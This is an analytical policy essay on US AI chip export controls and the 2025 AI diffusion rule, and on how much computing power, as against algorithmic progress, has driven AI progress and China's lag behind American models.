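Much of the speech was about adoption, where the compute-centric view is of little help. Sullivan warned that the United States could have the best AI and still "lose because we didn't put it on the field". The memorandum therefore directed agencies to find easier ways of working with AI companies and cloud providers. It also pushed them to share computing resources, because general-purpose models cost more to train and run than older, specialised ones, and called for a framework of limits on how agencies could use AI. Sullivan expected these limits to speed up adoption, just as safety standards had allowed early trains to run faster.

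The government would have had less reason to worry about any of this if it had believed that chips alone would decide the contest. But CSET's researchers noticed that the memorandum did not name the military applications that frontier models would make possible. It assumed that leading in these models would bring a military advantage, much as the October 2023 chip rule had.

Near the end, Sullivan previewed a policy on how AI should spread around the world. The government would manage exports of the chips needed for frontier models, while giving other countries broad access to computing power "behind the bleeding-edge" for uses such as health and farming.

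### January 2025: a limit for most of the world

BIS published the policy as the AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a shift from "a simple line drawn around China and a small handful of countries" to rules on where chips could go, how many, and under what security. The rule divided the world into three groups. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an online archive of AI policy, gives the terms for each.

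| Group | AI chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national limit | Allowed, with security conditions |
| Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | 790 million units of processing performance per country for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions | Normally refused |
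| China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | Normally refused | Normally refused |

The unit in the middle row is the score that BIS already used for single chips, added up over all the chips a country received. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit works out as:

790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Newer chips have higher scores, so a country buying them would reach its limit with fewer chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same figure of 50,000 advanced chips and says a government could double that number by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and security.

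If all 50,000 chips were in one cluster and ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. A country at its limit could have trained a model about as large as the leading ones of early 2025. But the limit covered three years, and if the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would be 64 times as big by the end. Most countries would have had enough compute for ordinary uses of AI while falling further behind in training, which fits the White House's stated aim of "keeping frontier training at home". The three-year period is compatible with an expectation that powerful AI was close, but BIS planned to review later limits every year.

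An exemption made the national limit looser than it looks. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million units a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence or using up the country's share. Thirty unrelated buyers could get as many chips in one year as the national limit allowed in three. The exemption was meant for universities and hospitals, but it would also have given smugglers a reason to set up many small companies.

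Large cloud companies from the United States and its 18 partners could apply for trusted status, which let them build data centres abroad that were exempt from the national limits. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power within the partner group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A trusted company based in one of the middle countries could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the national limit. The strict security conditions for trusted companies included guards or intrusion alarms around the clock, server rooms without windows, and limits on how fast data could leave any system that held advanced model weights.

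The US government could now offer access to compute as well as withhold it, and officials hoped these terms would give foreign governments and companies a reason to accept American security standards.

### Controlling a file by counting operations

The diffusion rule also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. This was meant to stop finished models from being copied, which chip controls can't prevent. The rule also covered models made abroad, because BIS extended the foreign direct product rule from chips to weights. A company that trained a model above the threshold in a foreign data centre, using chips under American export controls, needed an American licence to export the weights.

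The control did not apply to weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, closed models trained with fewer would be exempt. This limit would have risen as open models improved, which partly answered Hooker's objection to fixed limits.

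Her other objections are stronger here than they were against the reporting duty. If a company in Warsaw had wanted to run an American model on its own computers, the rule would normally have denied it the weights because of the number of operations used in training, whatever tests showed about the model's dangers. The rule did not restrict inference, so the same company could have used the model over the internet. It also let trusted companies adapt a controlled model if this took no more than a quarter of the original training compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that adaptation usually took around 1%, and the highest figure they knew of for a large model was about 14%, so almost any adaptation would have been within the limit.

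Nvidia objected on the day the rule came out. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, wrote that officials had drafted more than 200 pages of regulation in secret, that the rule would weaken America's position without improving its security, and that it would cover technology already common in gaming computers. The last point was weak, because sellers could still ship chips to nearly every country without applying for a licence if the chips weren't designed or marketed for data centres.

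Nvidia's complaint about America's position was more serious, though the company had an obvious interest in making it. Sullivan had said in October that he wanted other countries to choose American technology before they became committed to China's. Limiting sales to India or Poland gave those countries a reason to look for another supplier. The Treasury had earlier made the same argument about China, but Washington wanted these countries as partners. In 2025 China had few advanced chips to spare for export, so the risk was longer-term.

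### What survives in law

The rule took effect on publication, but companies had until May 15 to comply, as Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) notes. On May 13, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it and promised a replacement. The national limits and the control on weights never took effect in practice.

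The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule in force since November 19, 2026 formally removes most of it, including the control on weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips and an exception for chip manufacturers.

The new rule covers remote use, which Biden's officials had left mostly unregulated. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. They also need one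 for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears buyers will pass them on. BIS (2026) credits the drafting to the NSC and the Treasury, the department that had argued hardest against the original controls.

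## Has computing power proved to be the main driver of AI progress?

The chip controls and the limits on AI models both relied on the claims that compute predicts how capable a model will be and that compute is the input in shortest supply. Officials planning the first controls in 2021 had as evidence the early scaling laws and a few large models. The evidence is now much better, but there is less of it after 2024 because outsiders know little about the compute used for newer models.

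### Ten thousand times the compute

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which gives a range of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute has doubled every five months and increased about 10,000 times in total. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

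Developers used more chips at once, ran them for longer and bought better ones. Most of the growth in compute came from spending more. Since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, so developers have had to pay about 3.5 times as much to get five times the compute.

AI models became far more capable over these years, but it is hard to tell whether compute mattered most, because developers were also improving their methods and data as compute grew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency improved by a factor of two to six each year, while training datasets grew by a factor of about 2.5.

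### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually express better methods as an equivalent amount of compute. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, it counts as a doubling of compute. They multiply physical compute by all such gains to get "effective compute".

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated these gains from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using their results at predicting text from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They took Hoffmann's formula for loss, left out the constant for unpredictable text, and added the passage of time:

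L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a starting date. The rates a and b measure how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. If a were 0.7, for example, one parameter after a year would be as effective as two at the start. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models they had left out when fitting it.

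"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, improvements at about this rate would increase efficiency by a factor of 22,000, while physical compute grew about a million times. Because these factors multiply, they can be compared by counting tenfold increases. Compute had 6 and efficiency had 4.3, so compute supplied 58% of the combined growth.

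Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models. They estimated each factor's contribution to the improvement by averaging its effect over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement. Between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3, a larger model and more training text accounted for about 93%.

Their formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence, Ho acknowledged that correcting this might make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. But he thought the older estimate missed improvements made after the main training run. With those included, his best guess was that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, though he considered anything from twofold to 50-fold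 plausible and acknowledged that his estimate was somewhat arbitrary.

### What a two-year-old limit means now

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 used a limit of 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a fixed ability halves every eight months, it halves three times in two years, so a developer can now get the same ability with an eighth of the compute:

10^26 / 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

A regulator who wanted to keep covering models of the same ability would have to lower the compute limit. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year, or 25-fold over two years. An unchanged limit therefore covers more of the big companies' models but misses smaller ones that are just as capable as those it was written for.

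The answer depends heavily on how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the most efficient model to reach each level and estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Fall over two years | Compute that now matches 10^26 |
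|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 8 times | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10^24 |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 3 × 10^22 |

At the highest rate, a tenth of GPT-3's compute would be enough to match a model that was among the largest in the world two years ago. That is hard to believe for a model trained from scratch. Distillation may explain the high rate, since estimates usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train the large model whose outputs it learned from.

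Even the slower rates are a problem for policies that rely on compute limits. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if efficiency keeps improving, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

### Improvements that need scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that most of the past savings from algorithmic progress were available only to developers with a lot of compute.

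Researchers took a small modern Transformer, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Adding estimates for other known improvements brought the total to under 100, far short of the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had calculated.

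To explain the gap, Gundlach's team trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends to the models of 2023, the team estimated that the switch to Transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352, and that Hoffmann's recipe for balancing model size and the amount of training text improved it by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes accounted for 88% of a total 3,360-fold gain.

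If they are right, progress in algorithms and progress in compute are not fully separate. A developer who adopted the Transformer would have gained little from it without more chips, but would have gained more each year as its training runs grew, even without inventing anything. Part of the progress that Ho and colleagues credited to algorithms would then also be due to compute, which would strengthen the compute-centric view.

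It also makes past rates of progress a poor guide to future ones. A series of ever larger Transformers of the same design seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A laboratory that already uses Transformers can't repeat the gain from switching away from LSTMs.

These conclusions rest on very small experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's size, and the researchers extrapolated their results across several orders of magnitude of compute. They also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the gains in efficiency. Epoch cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU but took about the same amount of compute to train. That comparison implies gains of two to five times a year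 with no increase in scale.

### The best models and the rest

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the newest full breakdown of what contributes to model performance. It compares the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It separates the effect of training compute from the effects of progress shared by all developers, the advantages of particular companies, and factors specific to each model.

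Compute explained only about a third of the differences in scores across all the models, but 80% to 90% of the performance of the best ones. The researchers estimated that training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of the period, and GPT-4.5, the top model at the end. Shared progress over the same period was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

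The figure of 5,000 is doubtful because it depends on an outside estimate that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of more than a year later. If training GPT-4.5 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, compute grew by a factor of about 630.

The conclusion still holds after this correction. Mertens and colleagues measured performance in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and found that each tenfold increase in compute added 0.79. With the correction, compute would have contributed about 2.2 instead of 2.9, still more than twice the combined 1.0 from shared progress and OpenAI's advantage over Meta. The researchers also got similar results after removing the models with the most speculative figures.

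For weaker models, methods mattered much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and the most efficient company got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. So compute was a good guide to who could build the best model, but a poor one to who could match a model that was a year or two old. This is somewhat reassuring for officials trying to stay ahead of China, but not for those trying to keep a particular ability out of Chinese hands.

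Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which had become the most capable kind by the end of their period.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Developers make them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training, the long stage in which the model learns to predict text. The original scaling laws describe pre-training.

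Until then, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the new techniques let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. For example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million and $2 million.

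OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. The case for compute limits had relied on the most expensive models being reliably the best, and this was no longer true.

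The pace of improvement didn't slow. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

As a rough calculation, if the training compute for the best models tripled over those two and a half years while efficiency improved threefold each year, compute accounted for only 29% of the growth in effective compute. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the share was 16%. Mertens and colleagues found a share of 80% to 90%. Their estimate was higher mainly because they left out reasoning models and treated the enormous GPT-4.5 as the best model at the end of their period.

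But reasoning models need more compute after training. A model uses about the same number of operations for each token, so one that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning uses 100 times as much compute as one that gives a 200-token answer. If longer reasoning produces better answers, what a user can do with a model depends partly on how many chips are available to run it. Better algorithms also make models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, of which better algorithms account for a factor of about 3.

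Companies' total use of chips has also kept growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half to serve its users.

The compute-centric view is consistent with all this if it refers to total chips rather than the largest training cluster. That version fits the export controls quite well, since they restricted chips regardless of the buyer's intended use, but it fits poorly with a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. It is also harder to test. No formula connects a company's total chips to its models' abilities, and causation can run the other way, since a company with a popular model has to buy more chips to serve its customers.

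Counting operations also becomes less informative because memory can matter more than arithmetic for inference, as the H20 showed. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

### Experiments use chips too

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and training that never reached a public product. Hoffmann's team did similar experimental work, training over 400 models to find its recipe.

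Small experiments can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A University of Chicago team reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the biggest past breakthroughs it studied had needed large amounts of compute to develop and check. Gundlach's results suggest that an idea may also look useless in a small model but work very well in a large one. A laboratory with few chips might never notice such an idea.

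If so, a country short of chips would build smaller models and also make fewer discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws the related conclusion that attempts to limit algorithmic progress without limiting compute would probably be ineffective.

It is unclear how much skilled researchers can achieve without large experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt to measure this as inconclusive. The experiments also only need to be run once. After DeepMind published Hoffmann's recipe, any developer could use it without training 400 models first. Scarce compute makes discovery harder, but a country can still learn what others have discovered unless they keep it secret.

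Companies have also started using research chips to run AI models that do some of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If such models could keep speeding up AI progress on a fixed number of chips, compute would no longer limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9% and rising.

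Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used a different model and found that progress sustained itself in 49% of simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability because the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, which is the number researchers disagree about most.

### Is compute the scarce input?

AI companies behave as if they need more compute. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

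The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The leading laboratories have been able to increase their compute faster than this because they still use a minority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that they may use a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

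Other inputs are expensive too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. High spending on chips therefore shows that compute is scarce, but not that it is the only scarce input.

Having more chips does not guarantee a better model either. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta's main AI laboratory used the equivalent of about 1.0 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with wide and overlapping ranges. The three leading models that Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page compared in September 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Something other than compute must explain most of the difference between Meta and Anthropic. It is more accurate to say that a company needs a very large number of chips to compete at all,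 and that its position among companies that have them depends on how well it uses them.

### Had scaling hit a wall?

In February 2026 a Brookings commentary argued that scaling "seems to have hit a wall". It described recent gains as modest improvements on some benchmarks and predicted that future progress would come from useful applications. On this view, if more compute no longer led towards superintelligence, strict chip controls were shutting American companies out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit.

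GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger model, disappointed many people. As Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains, it added to doubts about scaling that were already growing inside AI companies. GPT-5 then broke with OpenAI's practice of making each generation about 100 times larger than the last.

Results from later in 2026 show that progress had not stalled. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a Tier 4 score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 98% for the new model. Epoch AI, which runs the test, had revised the problems in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But it declared the tier saturated, meaning the problems had become too easy to tell the best models apart.

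Benchmarks can exaggerate how useful a model is. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee. But these results don't vindicate the Brookings argument that models would improve little while their applications improved a lot.

Brookings was right on the narrower point that, in 2025, making pre-training bigger had brought less than companies hoped, and they found cheaper ways to improve their models. They could do this because reinforcement learning had started with so little compute that developers could increase the amount many times over at little cost. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this easy growth to run out within about a year and predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

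It is not publicly known whether computing power has been the main driver. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That is compatible with a much larger training run but doesn't establish that there was one. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, includes a guess that one of the leading models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2.6 times as much as Grok 4. Without reliable figures, nobody outside the companies can repeat the work of Mertens and colleagues for the models that saturated FrontierMath.

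If the compute behind the best models returned to growing fivefold a year, it likely supplied between 41% and 59% of the growth in effective compute. The higher figure assumes that efficiency improved threefold a year, and the lower figure assumes tenfold.

An estimate based on a different measure of ability is similar. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied how this length had grown alongside compute since 2019. Tadepalli takes a figure of 46% from their work for the contribution of better software, which leaves 54% for compute, though he considers anything from 29% to 69% possible.

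Compute was probably responsible for about half of AI progress, which makes it the largest single input on some estimates but not on others. These figures cover only the compute used to train the models themselves. Some of the other half came from experiments that also needed chips, but companies have not published enough about those experiments for outsiders to work out how much.

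## What did the chip controls achieve, and at what cost?

If computing power accounts for about half of AI progress, a country short of chips should fall behind, but by less than the shortage suggests. Something like this has happened to China. In 2026 its leading chip designer is producing about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, while its best AI models trail the American ones by months. Defenders of the export controls tend to cite the gap in chips, while critics tend to cite how close the models are.

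The controls were meant to widen the compute gap, the difference between the AI computing power available to the United States and to China. CSIS argued in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the controls are primarily about AI, not semiconductors. A wider compute gap would therefore have achieved little if Chinese AI had still been as good as American AI.

### How far behind is China in computing power?

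McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would probably produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, even if everything went well for it. He had made the calculation in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, by multiplying the number of chips each company would make by the performance of each chip. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which he called very aggressive assumptions. Huawei's projected output still fell from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% to 2% over those three years, because Nvidia's chips were improving much faster. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027.

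McGuire helped write the controls, so it matters that others get similar results. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would do the work of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's the work of 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, the share reaches 6%. The real gap is probably wider, since Nvidia's better software lets customers use more of each chip's capacity. However, McGuire's number of chips for 2025 was less aggressive than it seemed. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that Huawei shipped about 812,000 that year.

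Huawei's main constraint at the moment is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. By Epoch AI's estimate, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and China's own factories can supply high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through the end of 2028. TSMC also illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI processors in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two of these pieces, so that was enough for about 1.5 million chips.

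The controls on chipmaking equipment did not stop China at the limit officials had set, but China seems to have stalled not far beyond it. The October 2022 rule covered factories making logic chips at 16 nm or better, and China's SMIC now makes them at about 7 nm. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, pointed out to Buchanan that sales of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls, partly because BIS would list one factory but not the one across the street. But SMIC still has no EUV machines, and Epoch AI expects it to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

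CSET's researchers had expected the handicap to be higher costs. Epoch AI's rough prices, $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, imply that a dollar buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia, but about the same memory speed. A rich company or a government could pay the extra cost of Huawei's chips, but there aren't enough for sale. SMIC's factories for advanced chips are already running at over 93% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

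The shortage is also evident at Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite photographs to estimate how much electricity its computers could use, then combined this with figures for Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably there. They estimated that it held about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They think only two other sites in China are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

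Epoch AI tracks the world's largest AI data centres, and the leader in August 2024 was a Google site with the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. By this measure, Horinger is 27 months behind.

None of these figures compares all the compute in China with all the compute in the United States. Nvidia sells to the whole world, Huawei is not China's only chip designer, and Chinese companies use a lot of foreign chips, many of them rented. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power available to China over the internet in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s, more than Huawei will produce that year. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it came out in October, before the American government restricted this kind of rental. Before that restriction, Chinese developers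 clearly had more compute than Huawei's output suggested.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, although the United States would keep far more computing power. About a year later, Mallaby estimated that China was three to six months behind. His guest, McGuire, said the size of the gap was "a little hard to say". In October 2026, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek also estimated the gap at about three to six months in internal discussions, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information.

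These are informal judgments, and the accounts don't explain how anyone reached them. The lag also depends on the task, since a model can be three months behind in mathematics and a year behind in something else. But Mallaby and a group of Chinese engineers gave the same range, and nobody involved estimated a lag of years.

China is more than two years behind in its largest data centres and perhaps half a year behind in its models. Better algorithms explain some of the difference, because they let a follower match the leader's earlier results with fewer chips, but they probably don't explain all of it. Even if the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which is towards the faster end of the estimates, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's compute would need about 14 months to reach the leader's current level. American companies don't put all their chips into one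 model, which narrows the gap in training compute. Chinese companies were also renting Nvidia chips and learning directly from American models.

McGuire considers China equal or superior to the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves computing power as the only American advantage. If he is right, an enormous advantage in chips has produced a lead of only three to six months. He would answer that the proper comparison is with what would have happened if China had the chips as well, in which case it might be ahead. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on his generous assessment of China's other strengths, and no one can observe what would have happened.

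### What DeepSeek showed

Two models from DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a hedge fund, led to a public argument about what the chip controls had achieved. In December 2024, more than two years after the controls took effect, DeepSeek released V3, a language model that performed about as well as leading American models. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or about eight weeks on the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost $5.576 million, which was very little for such a good model.

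A large part of the saving came from the design of the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is slightly less than Falcon 180B, a much weaker model, needed a year earlier. It is also about a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations that triggered American reporting rules at the time.

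The $5.576 million covered only the final training of V3. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also left out salaries, and it priced the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for exactly as long as it needed them. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that private guesses put the true cost nearer $500 million, about 90 times as much, though he offered the number as speculation. If final training took a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as it reportedly did at OpenAI in 2024, all of that compute would have cost about $56 million. The $500 million guess must therefore include much more than experiments, such as buying chips and building data centres.

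Mallaby, who had supported the controls in 2022, saw DeepSeek as a blow to the policy whatever the exact cost, because China had produced very good AI despite the controls. McGuire said it hadn't surprised him, because in 2025 a developer could still make a fairly advanced model with relatively few chips. The officials had expected the controls to work gradually, which he compared to "boiling the frog". They thought a shortage of chips would do more harm as each new model took more chips to train.

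V3 is a poor test of what the controls could do, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly drafted, but it doesn't show how a Chinese company would have done without such chips.

On the other hand, 2,048 chips is a very small number. Estevez told The Wire China that smuggling couldn't supply chips in the volume China needed, only "a little drip here, a little drip there", but that amount would have been enough for V3. Even strict controls would probably not have stopped China from getting a model of this kind, so chip controls were the wrong tool for officials who wanted to deny China a particular ability once American companies had it.

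### Will the controls bite harder?

In his reply to Mallaby, McGuire said it was "not impossible" that by 2027 or 2028 China would lack the compute to train a frontier model in any reasonable time, assuming the United States didn't supply it. The figures for Horinger allow a rough check of this prediction.

If the chips at Horinger ran at 40% of their maximum speed, a training run as large as Grok 4's would take them about six months, which is slow but feasible. Colossus 2 would need 13 days. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year for two more years, they will be 25 times as big, and Horinger would need about 12 years for one. Even if Huawei had put every chip it made in 2026 into a single data centre and given it all to one developer, a run that size would take about 14 months. McGuire's prediction is plausible if training keeps growing at that rate and the best models come from the largest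 runs.

The second condition is the weaker one, because the largest training runs stopped reliably producing the best models once reasoning models arrived. If developers keep finding ways to improve their models with less compute, the controls will have less effect than the growth in data centres suggests. So far the compute gap has widened as McGuire expected, but his side can't yet show that the gap between the models has widened comparably.

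There is better evidence that the shortage is already hurting Chinese companies. Moonshot AI, one of DeepSeek's competitors, suspended new subscriptions after launching its Kimi K3 model in 2026 to save compute for existing customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview, before the company was famous, that its problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek again described access to compute as its biggest constraint in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Companies have other reasons to say this, since it excuses a weaker product and might persuade Washington to relax the controls. Moonshot's suspension is harder to explain that way, because it meant turning away paying customers.

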